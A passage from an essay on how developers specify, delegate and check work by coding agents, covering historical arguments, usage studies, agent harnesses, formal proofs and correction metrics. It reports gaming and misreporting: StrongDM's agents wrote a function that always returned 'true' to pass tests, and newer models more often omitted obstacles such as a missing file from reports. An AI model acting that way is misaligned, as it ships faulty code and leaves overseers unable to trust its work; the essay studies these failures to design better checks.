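Tang and colleagues' findings give a rough idea of how often different causes lead to breakdowns between developers and agents. Excluding undetermined cases, the percentages for the six remaining causes add up to 79.2. Underspecified requests account for 15.4 of these points, or about 19%, and failures to follow a clear instruction account for 36.5, or about 46%. The other 35% covers the agent's remaining errors, which, at face value, a more careful agent could also have avoided without more information from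 the developer.

The share of underspecified requests is higher in code editors (23%) than on the command line (13%).

These percentages are shares of labels, and 6% of episodes have two causes. An underspecified request contributed to 21% of the episodes with a known cause. The episodes with undetermined causes could change the estimate more. If all of them came from underspecified requests, such requests would account for 42% of all episodes instead of 15%. The true figure is probably well below 42%, because undetermined causes are most common for faulty code and false reports, which are usually the agent's own errors.

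The estimate also leaves out wishes like the one in the owner's $8 message, because the agent had not departed from anything the owner wanted at the time. Baumann and colleagues count such changes of mind as pushback but don't report them separately, so neither dataset shows how often developers discover what they want by looking at the result.

### Instructions in ordinary language

Computer scientists were arguing about how much a person can specify in advance long before coding agents existed. Three essays from 1979 to 1987 each identify something in programming that is hard to hand over to a machine. One reply today is that a capable model doesn't need a complete statement of what the developer wants, because it can infer the rest from the project, the conversation and what people usually want. In support of this, Raghavendra and colleagues found that the best models' plans can cover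 most of a list of requirements that the models have never seen.

In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, Dijkstra (1979) argued that letting people instruct computers in English or Dutch would not make computers easier to use. Communication between person and machine is also work, he wrote, and a badly chosen way of communicating can add work for both. People who wanted natural language programming, he argued, wrongly assumed that giving the machine more of the work would leave less for the person. He wrote that they also blamed the machine for carrying out instructions that contained an obvious mistake.

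He also thought that formal notation was a help rather than a burden, because following its few simple rules excludes many kinds of nonsense that are hard to avoid in ordinary language. He argued that Greek mathematics stalled because it relied on words and pictures, and that symbols now let schoolchildren do what once took a genius. He wrote that what people call the naturalness of their own language is the ease of making "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious".

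For example, someone who states the shop's discount rule in English can easily overlook what happens at exactly $100, but anyone who writes it in code has to choose.

People with no training in programming now get working software by describing it in ordinary language, so Dijkstra was wrong to suspect that machines programmed this way would be as hard to use as to build. But his point about hidden nonsense matters more when a model infers intent. A traditional programming tool stops with an error message at certain kinds of gap, while an agent fills them with something plausible, so the developer receives a finished feature and no warning. Better inference makes wrong guesses rarer, but the remaining ones are no easier to notice.

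Developers still use exact notation where they need it. A test that expects a price of $90 for a $100 order is a formal statement, even if the rest of the request is in English. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers may end up using ordinary language, or perhaps a new notation that combines its expressiveness with the precision of code. Until such a notation exists, it makes sense to write most of a request in English and add exact examples where a plausible misreading would cause serious problems.

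### Deciding what to build

*No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1987) divides the difficulties of software into essential and accidental. The essential work is to specify, design and test the concepts that make up the software, such as its data and rules. The accidental work is to express those concepts in a programming language. Brooks predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade.

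Brooks's argument is partly arithmetic. If essential work takes up a share *e* of a project's time, removing all the other, accidental work makes the project at most 1/*e* times as fast. A tenfold gain requires accidental work to take up at least nine-tenths of the time, and Brooks doubted that it does. If deciding what to build takes 40% of the time, instant and flawless coding would make the project at most 2.5 times as fast.

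Brooks applied the same argument to artificial intelligence. He wrote that the hard part of building software is "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it".

The reply about inference weakens one half of this argument, because a task can be essential in Brooks's sense without needing a person. Brooks counted design and testing as essential, and agents now do a good deal of both. Many design questions, such as how to store an order or round a price, have conventional answers that appear thousands of times in a model's training data.

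The other half holds up better. Brooks wrote that "the client does not know what he wants", and that nobody can specify a modern software product completely and correctly before trying some versions of it. This claim is about the client, so a more capable builder doesn't change it. A model can't infer a preference the owner hasn't formed. It can only predict, as an experienced designer might, what the owner will want on seeing the checkout. Such predictions should work better for common wishes, like the $8 message, than for unusual ones.

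Brooks's remedy was to build prototypes early and to grow software from a simple version that already runs. With agents, this takes much less work. The owner could compare three rough versions of a checkout in an afternoon and choose one before anybody builds the real thing. The owner still has to review the drafts, but chooses among them instead of correcting finished work.

Agents also have to get better at inferring intent as jobs get larger, because larger jobs involve more decisions. If a feature leaves 20 choices open and the agent guesses each one correctly 95% of the time, it makes one wrong guess on average. With 200 open choices, it makes ten, and it would need to be right 99.5% of the time to average one. Some of these choices depend on who is asking. In an example by Wang and colleagues, "be more conservative" means something different when a retiree says it about their investments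 than when a recent graduate does.

### What the documents leave out

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, with the code and documentation as by-products. He called this understanding a theory, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People who have the theory can explain how the program relates to the activity it supports and why each part is the way it is, and can respond sensibly when somebody wants a change.

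His main example is a compiler. One group had built a good one, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. The second group had the full code, extensive design notes and personal advice from the first group. In several major cases it still proposed additions that would have ruined the compiler's simple structure, although the existing design already had facilities for what was needed and the documentation discussed them at length. The first group noticed immediately and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's help. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made it useless.

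Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that understands it breaks up, even if people go on running it. He considered it "strictly impossible" to recover that understanding from documents alone, and advised new teams to discard the old code and start again.

An agent that opens an unfamiliar project is in much the same position as the second group. It has the code and the notes, but usually no access to the authors. Yet agents regularly fix bugs in projects they have never seen, so they can recover at least enough understanding to do that.

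Naur's explanation of why documents fall short also looks weaker than it did in 1985. He argued that to change a program well, a programmer has to see how a new demand resembles something the program already does, and that nobody can write down criteria for this resemblance, any more than for the resemblance between faces or tunes. But trained models recognise faces and tunes without written criteria. Naur may have been wrong that only people can have a theory of a program, even if such a theory can't be reduced to rules.

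His definition can be tested. Researchers could repeat the compiler case with an agent in place of the second group, and have the original authors judge its proposals. METR's study of open-source maintainers came close to this, and poor code quality was one reason the maintainers rejected agents' changes that had passed the tests.

Naur's argument is strongest for knowledge that nobody has recorded. If the shop offers a discount only because a competitor does, an agent can't learn this from the project, so it won't realise that the discount should end when the competitor's does. Naur also warned that a rebuilt theory may differ from the original. An agent can rebuild its understanding in minutes, but it may do so in every session and get a slightly different result each time. A developer who knows the program may notice the difference, but perhaps nobody will if the developer has stopped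 reading the code.

### Who makes the decisions now

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures how much people handed over in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, run by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and divided them into planning (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) and execution (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run). On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

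People therefore already leave nearly a third of planning to the agent, whether or not they mean to. The 70% includes any decisions people kept that the agent could have made well, so it doesn't measure how much planning people have to do themselves. The count also weights all decisions equally, so choosing to offer a discount counts no more than choosing to test it. Anyone who makes a request has already decided something about what to do, so the human share is unlikely ever to reach zero.

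Anthropic also had a model rate each person's expertise in the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to check, and whether they corrected the agent more often than it corrected them. The rating did not depend on being a programmer, so an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can state exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and notice the unusual month-end case it gets wrong.

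Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. A session counted as a verified success if the model rated the person's aim as achieved and found hard evidence of it, such as passing tests or a commit. Novices had at least partial success in 77% of sessions, and the others in 91% to 92%. Most of the improvement was between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to provide most of the benefit.

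Knowing how to program mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Brooks's argument would predict this if agents have taken over much of the accidental work. The accountant can put the bookkeeping rules in the first message, while a novice may not learn that such rules exist until the accounts don't balance.

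Expertise also helps people recover when something goes wrong. When sessions showed clear signs of trouble, such as errors or failed tests, novices still reached verified success in 4% of them, compared with 15% for experts. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

Part of the gap may come from the method, because Anthropic rated expertise and success from the same transcripts. In a session that goes badly, the agent may have to correct the person more often, which makes the person look like a novice. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated value, but this doesn't remove the problem.

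Even so, an agent took about 12 actions after a typical expert prompt, compared with about five after a typical novice prompt. People who know what they want can apparently hand over more at once.

### Delegating judgement as well as coding

Models are capable of planning. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether they can choose good experiments in AI research, such as what to try next when training a small language model. The model being tested proposed each experiment and interpreted the result, while the same separate coding agent wrote and ran the code in every run. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single high-end processor.

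Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who used the same coding agent under the same limits. They compared each model with the best human attempt at each of the eight tasks. If the expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score the model reached in 10, the model counted as twice as efficient. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs.

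Choosing the next experiment is a planning decision as Anthropic uses the term, so people may well be able to hand over more than 30% of their planning. But everyone in this test knew the goal. Jaffe and Sherburn set the research problem and told the participants how they would score the results.

Four of the tasks were also run with the scoring rule hidden, which is closer to a developer leaving out what counts as success. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts never tried this version, so their efficiency might have fallen just as much. Both models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that matched its guess about the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused part of its training data, which often predicted the real score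 poorly.

If hiding the goal does halve efficiency, the loss may not last long. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that pace continues and also applies to hidden goals, the leading models in about three months would do as well without the scoring rule as current ones do with it.

Models have done worse at judging which goals are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models' choices between pairs of AI safety research proposals with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The margin of error was about ten percentage points, so even this result is compatible with guessing. The researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time, so a model that had learned one researcher's taste perfectly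 would still disagree with others fairly often.

The two benchmarks suggest that people can delegate the most judgement when they can measure the goal. To raise the shop's profit, an agent could try thresholds of $80, $100 and $120 and keep the one that earns the most. But if the owner wants the shop to feel generous, someone has to decide what that means, and customers and staff may disagree.

### Correcting code that nobody reads

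As people hand over more, they get less practice at the work they supervise. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in industrial plants, where operators who mostly watch an automatic system still have to step in when it fails. Taking control requires manual skill, and diagnosing the fault requires an understanding of the process. Bainbridge noted that physical skills deteriorate when people don't use them. Experienced operators could bring a process to a new level smoothly with very few actions, while inexperienced operators made it swing above and below the target.

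Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) quotes Bainbridge's observation that automating the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder, and adds that people need time to switch from watching a system to controlling it. A developer who has let an agent write a shop's checkout code for six months may first have to study the code closely when a bug charges every customer twice.

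Bainbridge was writing about process plants. Developers have a safeguard that plant operators lacked, because a second agent can often diagnose the first one's mistake. But if the two agents disagree, the developer still has to decide which one is right.

Experiments show that AI help can interfere with learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which professional software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI help scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and were not significantly faster. Screen recordings suggested that people who engaged with the material kept more of what they learned than people who delegated the work. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who delegated may have been less interested in learning from the start.

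A trial by Contractor and Reyes, described in the same paper, had the opposite result. Among 211 participants, access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by a modest 0.27 standard deviations. Most of that gain remained after a week. The people who benefited had mainly asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it.

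Two more studies suggest that it matters how people use AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles without AI, then with optional help, then without it again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last round, and people asked more often when help was cheaper. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use went with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to teams at two elite programming contests.

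These studies measure whether people learn something new, while Bainbridge was concerned with experts who lose skills they already have. The evidence is therefore more worrying for new developers than for experienced ones. It gives little indication of how many years experienced developers can delegate work without losing their skills.

People who stop reading code can still correct some kinds of mistakes. Someone who knows the shop can see that gift cards are getting a discount, and can ask for the $8 message, without reading any code. Anthropic's figures for people outside software jobs suggest that this kind of knowledge helps a lot. But its measure of success relies on tests, commits and what people say in the session, so it wouldn't reveal a security flaw that nobody had noticed. Domain knowledge doesn't help much with such flaws, because the owner can't tell from the checkout page whether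 an attacker could read the customer list.

Developers probably need regular practice to keep their ability to find faults that don't show in the running product. For example, they can try to diagnose a bug before reading an agent's explanation of it, and when they delegate unfamiliar work, they can ask the agent to explain the solution as well as write the code. A team that gives up this practice needs another way to find these faults.

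## Directing by specification and machine-checked results

Some teams no longer read most of the code their agents write. They state what the software should do and leave much of the checking to other software. These checks range in strength from a language model's assessment of how a program behaved to a mathematical proof.

### A million lines at OpenAI

In August 2025, a team at OpenAI began building an internal product under the rule that nobody could write code by hand. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that Codex produced about a million lines in five months, including tests and documentation. The team, which grew from three engineers to seven, merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. It estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

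People could review pull requests but didn't have to. Each engineer merged an average of 3.5 a day, so reading them all would have meant more than 2,000 lines a day. Other agents did nearly all the reviewing. People set priorities, turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria and checked the outcomes.

Checking outcomes soon became the bottleneck, so the team equipped the agents to do some of the checking. An agent could start its own copy of the application, click through it, take screenshots, and read its logs and performance data. An engineer could then ask for a service to start in under 800 milliseconds, and the agent could measure whether it did. Some runs lasted more than six hours, often while the engineers slept.

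Codex also copied weak patterns already in the code. The team used to spend every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop". It later wrote its standards as rules and had agents look for violations and propose repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. The error messages from some of the automatic checks also include repair instructions for the agent.

When an agent struggled, the engineers asked what tool, rule or piece of documentation it lacked, and had Codex add it. They were still correcting the agent, but each correction applied to all later work. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on this account, argues that a good harness should direct human input to where it matters most, but does not have to remove it.

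Lopopolo works for OpenAI, which sells Codex, and the account gives no figures for how many bugs reached users or how many hours people spent checking. The users were OpenAI employees and a few outside testers, who would probably tolerate more faults than paying customers would. Lopopolo warns against expecting the same results elsewhere without a similar investment, and says the team doesn't yet know whether the design will stay coherent over several years.

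### Hidden scenarios at StrongDM

StrongDM makes security software that controls who can use a company's systems. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a three-person team there with an even stricter rule that people must neither write nor review code.

The agents' first shortcut was a function that always returned "true". If such a function were supposed to decide whether someone may open a file, it would pass every test in which the right answer is yes.

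The team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe a whole task from the user's point of view, and often stored them where the coding agents couldn't see them. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, compares this to hiring an outside team of testers. A language model judges what happens in each run, and the team calculates a score it calls satisfaction:

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user / all runs

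A high overall score can hide a serious fault. If 980 of 1,000 runs go well, satisfaction is 98%, but the 20 bad runs might all come from one scenario, in which a dismissed employee tries to log in and the software lets them in every time. Someone has to check the result for each scenario as well as the total.

Running thousands of scenarios an hour against real services would exceed their usage limits and could do damage, so the team had agents build working imitations of six services, including Slack and the login service Okta. According to Willison, the agents worked mainly from public documentation, and the team aimed for full compatibility with popular software that connects to the real services. An imitation can still differ from the original in ways nobody documented, so a product could pass every scenario and fail for customers.

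People at StrongDM still decide what the software should do, choose the scenarios and correct the system as a whole. McCarthy publishes no satisfaction scores, failure rates or security findings. Willison saw working demonstrations as an invited guest in October 2025, which is some outside confirmation but not a security audit. He also doubts the economics of McCarthy's suggestion to spend at least $1,000 per engineer per day on AI models, or about $20,000 a month.

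Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the models that build the software and the models that judge it may share blind spots. It adds that nobody is clearly responsible for code no person has seen.

I find the objection about blind spots the most serious for this design. Hiding a scenario stops the agent from writing code to fit it, but doesn't give the judge a better understanding of what the customer wants. If the agent and the judge both wrongly assume that a dismissed employee keeps access until the end of the month, the judge will pass the faulty code unless a person has written down the right answer.

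### What a proof can check

Formal verification covers every possible input, while scenarios and tests cover only the cases somebody chose to run. A person or an agent writes a specification in logic, and a computer checks a proof that the program always meets it.

An obvious specification for a program that sorts a list of numbers is that the output must be in order. But a short proof would show that a useless program, one that always returns an empty list, meets this specification, because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

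The table shows some attempts to repair the specification, with the input 3, 1, 2, 1.

| What the specification requires | A wrong output it still allows |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | An empty list |
| It is in order and as long as the input | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| It also contains every value in the input | 1, 2, 2, 3 |
| It is in order and contains each value exactly as often as the input does | None |

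If *a* is the input and *b* is the output, the last version has two parts:

*b*₁ ≤ *b*₂ ≤ … ≤ *b*ₙ

count(*x*, *b*) = count(*x*, *a*) for every value *x*

One program that meets the specification starts with an empty output list and inserts the input's items one at a time, each just before the first larger item, or at the end if there is none. The empty list is in order, and each insertion keeps it in order because nothing before the new item is larger and everything after it is. Each insertion adds one item from the input and removes nothing, so the final list contains exactly the input's items. This argument establishes that the program is correct for lists of any length, which no number of tests could do.

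The specification still leaves out some requirements. It doesn't limit running time, so a program that tries every possible arrangement until it finds the right one also meets it, even though 20 different items have about 2.4 billion billion arrangements. It also doesn't settle whether two $50 orders keep their original sequence when a shop sorts its orders by price. Somebody has to notice that these requirements matter and add them.

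The same is true of the online shop's discount. Trying to prove that orders of $100 or more get 10% off would expose code that wrongly starts the discount above $100. But if the owner meant "above $100", a program proven to meet the stated rule would charge the wrong price for every order of exactly $100.

### How well agents write verified code

In the Dafny language, developers write the specification next to the code, and an automatic solver fills in much of the proof. Verus does something similar for Rust, a language popular for fast and secure software. Lean, which mathematicians also use, usually requires the author to supply more of the proof.

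In *A benchmark for vericoding* (September 2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The three sets contain different problems, so these figures can't be used to rank the languages. On Dafny tasks that required only verification, success had risen from 68% to 96% within a year.

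These results are more than a year old, and agents have since completed far larger proofs in Lean. The benchmark also supplied the specifications, so it doesn't measure how well a model can write a specification that matches what a developer wants.

A developer doesn't have to trust the agent that wrote a proof, because a small program called the kernel checks every step, but they do have to know what the proof assumes. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault in Lean that made a nonsensical proof look valid. When Lean took a short piece of text from an impossibly distant position, its logical definition returned an empty text, but the compiled program returned the whole original. Combining the two results "proved" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction.

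The fault was outside the kernel. The false proof relied on an extra assumption that Lean's compiled code is correct, and a single command that lists a proof's assumptions revealed it. Lean's developers fixed the problem within five days. Anyone who accepts a proof without reading it should still read its statement and its list of assumptions, which are both short.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

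Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, but mathematicians expected that translating it into a form a computer could check would take years. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents completed the translation in eleven days.

People had little to do with the mathematics. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, they wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and no other Lean code. They also encouraged the agents and commented on priorities. For example, Tianyi Peng, the researcher who started the project, told the agents that one construction "sounds high priority" and that they should finish a theorem by the mathematician Barry Mazur soon. Anthropic calls these instructions occasional but doesn't count them, so nobody can compare their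 frequency with that of corrections in ordinary coding sessions.

The most important human correction came before the successful run. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia research lab, says the proof was too large and interconnected for any single agent. In earlier attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively, so the team moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group at Columbia University had developed. It keeps a shared map of statements that shows how they depend on each other and which still need a proof. As at OpenAI, people fixed the working environment and left the individual steps to the agents.

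The agents also corrected one another. Before trying to prove a statement, they usually had other agents check that it was true. On the last morning, one agent approved a false statement because it had reasoned through a case instead of computing it. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample before anyone had started on a proof. About an hour and a half before the end, a different agent objected to a second statement, and the agent that had approved that statement found its own mistake and decided to post a correction. Lean would not have accepted a proof of either statement, so the reviews mainly prevented wasted work.

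Prove2Me checks each proof separately, so the team also had to check that they fitted together. The team recompiled the 29,511 theorems outside the platform, then built them as a single project that would fail if the final theorem depended on anything beyond Lean's three standard assumptions. A separate tool confirmed that the final theorem's statement was the intended one. A second, independently written kernel accepted the whole proof.

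The proof is correct but very hard to maintain. It has about 13 million lines, and roughly two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file. When the team upgraded Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs. Claude itself judged that the proof isn't readable as mathematics and that Mathlib could not accept it in its present form.

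### The enormous theorem

The finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry, and a theorem lists all of them. Around 100 mathematicians wrote its original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the proof, about 43 million lines long.

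People seem to have played a larger part in formalizing the classification of finite simple groups than in the Fermat project. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues mention that the team gave the agents an initial blueprint. They name 31 contributors, eight of them for mathematical work, but the list doesn't show how often anyone stepped in.

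The translation exposed many small errors in the published proof and 34 larger departures from the record that somebody had to resolve. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) describes as a true theorem with a wrong proof. A Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), says the false step was in a 1986 proof and that Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon on a repair, which required a new theorem.

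*AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes an earlier project at Tsinghua University, whose system translates the same body of work from the original papers and is designed to pause and hand doubtful points to a person. By August 2026, the system had finished four of the major theorems in about 994,000 lines of code.

Large machine-written proofs can be less repetitive than the one for Fermat's theorem. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* (November 2026) covers a 7,500-page reference work on geometry in 16 million lines. Axiom designed it as a single library that other proofs can build on.

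### Why most software is harder to specify

Fermat's theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians have agreed for centuries on what it means. It uses only ordinary arithmetic, so a bad definition somewhere in the 13 million lines can't change the meaning of the final statement. A human has more to check in the classification, because its statement relies on definitions of the groups on the list, and a definition that is too loose would make the theorem easier to prove. But those definitions are also in the published literature.

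The shop's owner has no such text to consult. The discount has to work with gift cards, vouchers and returns. The owner may also change the rule after seeing it in use, whereas a theorem's requirements stay the same.

Mathematicians can also accept an ugly proof, since any valid proof establishes the theorem, but customers notice if a correct checkout is slow or confusing. A failed proof attempt uses only time and computing, while a failed change to a live shop can charge people the wrong amount.

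Both teams also had a published proof to follow. Even when the agents working on the classification found a false step, they knew what they had to prove and could look for another way to prove it. But if an agent finds a contradiction in the shop's requirements, it can't tell from the code which requirement the owner would rather give up.

Some software resembles mathematics in that people can specify completely what it must do. Examples include sorting, data compression, file format conversion and some security rules. StrongDM could in principle prove that its code never grants access to a closed account. The proof would have to assume that Okta reports closed accounts correctly, so the team would still need to test the connection to the real service.

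### Five conditions for checking less of the code

When nobody reads the code, a fault stays out of the product only if a check covers it and the agent can't weaken that check. If a fault does get through, the harm depends on whether people can undo its effects, how soon they find out, and whether anyone can repair the cause. Moving oversight from the code to specifications and results therefore depends on these five conditions.

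A specification needs to capture the developer's goal. The developer can test this by asking a second agent for a program that meets the specification but does the wrong thing. If a sorting specification requires only that the output be in order, the agent might write a program that always returns an empty list. Given "orders of $100 or more get 10% off", it might write one that also discounts a $50 order, because the sentence doesn't mention smaller orders. If the agent keeps finding programs like these, the specification isn't ready to replace reading the code.

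**The check is independent of the agent.** Keeping tests out of the agent's reach prevents tampering, but the right answers must also come from a source other than the agent. In the Fermat project, a person supplied the statement and two separate kernels checked the proof. At StrongDM, a language model judges the work of other language models. A team can test such a judge by planting faults and counting how many it finds. Some should be misreadings of the request in code that otherwise works, because these are the mistakes two models are most likely to share.

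**Mistakes are reversible.** OpenAI's team merged changes with few obstacles, reasoning that mistakes were easy to correct and waiting held up work. This policy is reasonable for an internal product, though Lopopolo says it would be irresponsible for a team that produces code slowly. It would also be a poor rule for software that protects other systems, because restoring the old code doesn't recover data that an intruder has copied. A team should practise undoing a change, including its effects on data, before it relies on being able to.

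**The agent reports honestly.** A check covers only what somebody thought to specify, so people depend on the agent to mention other problems. Suppose the file that lists the shop's gift cards is missing, and the agent builds the discount without it. If no test involves gift cards, every test passes, and the owner learns that the file is missing only if the agent says so.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) shows that newer models don't necessarily improve on this. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Added instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions, so a developer using the same model with another harness might see more of them.

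It is safer if the harness also lists failed commands and missing files automatically. A developer can test an agent's honesty by removing a file it needs and reading its final report. The Fermat agents did well in a similar situation. When a person asked whether the theorem was finished, one agent replied that it was only "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". But Claude chose most of the excerpts that Anthropic published, so they may show the agents at their best.

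**A person can return to the code.** This matters when a check is wrong or the agents can't find a fault. OpenAI's team organises its code mainly so that Codex can understand it, and accepts code that doesn't match people's stylistic preferences. If developers already practise diagnosing bugs without an agent, timing them can show whether people can still step in.

The table applies the conditions to three of the projects.

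| Condition | Fermat's Last Theorem | OpenAI's product | StrongDM's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check captures the goal | Yes, in one line | Partly, and people still check outcomes | Only as far as the scenarios go |
| The check is independent | Yes | Weakly, since agents write the tests and most reviews | Partly, since scenarios are often hidden but a model judges them |
| Mistakes are reversible | Yes | Mostly, while it stays internal | Not if an intruder gets in |
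| Reports are honest | Good in the published excerpts | No figures | No figures |
| A person can return to the code | With great difficulty | Unknown over several years | Unknown |

The Fermat project does badly on the last condition, but this hardly affects confidence in the theorem, because anyone can run the kernel again. StrongDM has more need of people who can read the code, because its checks are weaker than a proof and its mistakes can be harder to undo. OpenAI's team can manage with imperfect checks as long as mistakes do little harm, but it would need better checks before releasing the same product to the public.

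Developers ask for some of these conditions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, more than half of the answers about what would justify giving agents more autonomy called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. A bounded agent can act only within set limits, which keeps its mistakes small. People can see what an observable agent is doing, so they don't have to rely on its own report.

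Developers don't seem to adjust autonomy much to the kind of work. They gave agents high autonomy most often for testing (53%) and documentation (51%), and least often for security (39%) and planning (34%). But the kind of work explained only about 2% of the variation in their ratings, while differences between developers explained about 28%. The categories are broad and most of the variation remained unexplained, so some developers may well have good reasons for their choices that the survey didn't capture.

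Respondents who gave agents more autonomy were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access or extra review for risky changes. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited their agents' actions, although logging is one of the easiest ways to see what an agent has done.

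## Measuring whether correction is falling

A team that logs its agents' work can count how often people step in, but a lower count doesn't necessarily mean the agents have improved. The count also falls when people stop checking the agents' work or split the same work into more sessions.

### Six counts for one team

Suppose the team behind the online shop compares two quarters. In the second quarter, it runs twice as many sessions, mostly shorter ones, and merges almost twice as many changes. The corrections per session in the table are real averages for Anthropic's staff, and the other figures are illustrative.

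| Measure | First quarter | Second quarter | Change | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections per session | 5.4 | 3.3 | −39% | Shorter sessions |
| Corrections per turn | 0.50 | 0.50 | None | Turns that do more work |
| Corrections per merged change | 6.0 | 4.0 | −33% | Smaller changes, and work the team threw away |
| Corrections in total | 540 | 660 | +22% | How much more the team produced |
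| Hours spent supervising | 120 | 110 | −8% | Whether people read carefully |
| Faults that reached users | 9 | 33 | +267% | Faults nobody has found yet |

The fall in the first row is 1 − 3.3/5.4, or 39%. With twice as many sessions, the developers make about 22% more corrections in total (2 × 3.3/5.4 ≈ 1.22). The total would have fallen only if the number of sessions had grown by less than about 64% (5.4/3.3 ≈ 1.64).

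Corrections per merged change is the best measure for judging the agent, as long as the changes are of similar size. A team planning its developers' week needs to know how many hours they spend supervising the agent, because reading a long diff and approving it takes time even though the developer corrects nothing.

The correction rate per turn can rise even when an agent improves. If a developer used to need three prompts to build a feature, and one of them was a correction, the rate was 33%. If a newer agent needs only two prompts, the request and one correction, the rate is 50%, although the developer makes no more corrections than before.

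Only the last row, faults per 100 merged changes, can distinguish a better agent from a less careful team. In the example, it rises from 10 to 20 while most of the other measures look stable or better. But this measure is slow, because a fault may take months to show.

### Evidence of a decline

The averages of 5.4 and 3.3 interventions come from Anthropic's own use of Claude Code in August and December 2025. Anthropic found that the success rate on its staff's most challenging tasks doubled over the same period, so people probably weren't just accepting worse results. But Claude judged both how hard the tasks were and whether they succeeded. The success rate also covers only the hardest of four groups of tasks, while the average number of interventions seems to cover all sessions. Anthropic doesn't define an intervention or give the number of sessions, so the total number of interventions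 could have risen or fallen.

Tang and colleagues cover a longer period and developers outside the company. From February 2025 to April 2026, visible breakdowns per turn fell by an average of 0.000264 a day, which adds up to about 12 fewer per 100 turns over the 15 months. That is a large drop, given that breakdowns averaged 13 per 100 turns in editors and 5 on the command line over the whole period.

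Part of the fall comes from developers moving from editors to the command line. But even if every developer had switched, the rate would have fallen by only about 8 per 100 turns, so it probably also fell within at least one of the two settings. This calculation is rough because a straight line may fit the data badly and because the mix of developers also changed, with the SWE-chat sessions, for example, beginning only in January 2026.

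Among Claude Code users in general, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic counts any broken code, including bugs that people wrote years ago. Over the same period, operating software rose from 14% to 21% of sessions, and writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%.

The share of sessions spent fixing would fall from 33% to 19% if the number of fixing sessions stayed constant while total sessions grew by 74%. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026 alone, so the number of fixing sessions probably rose.

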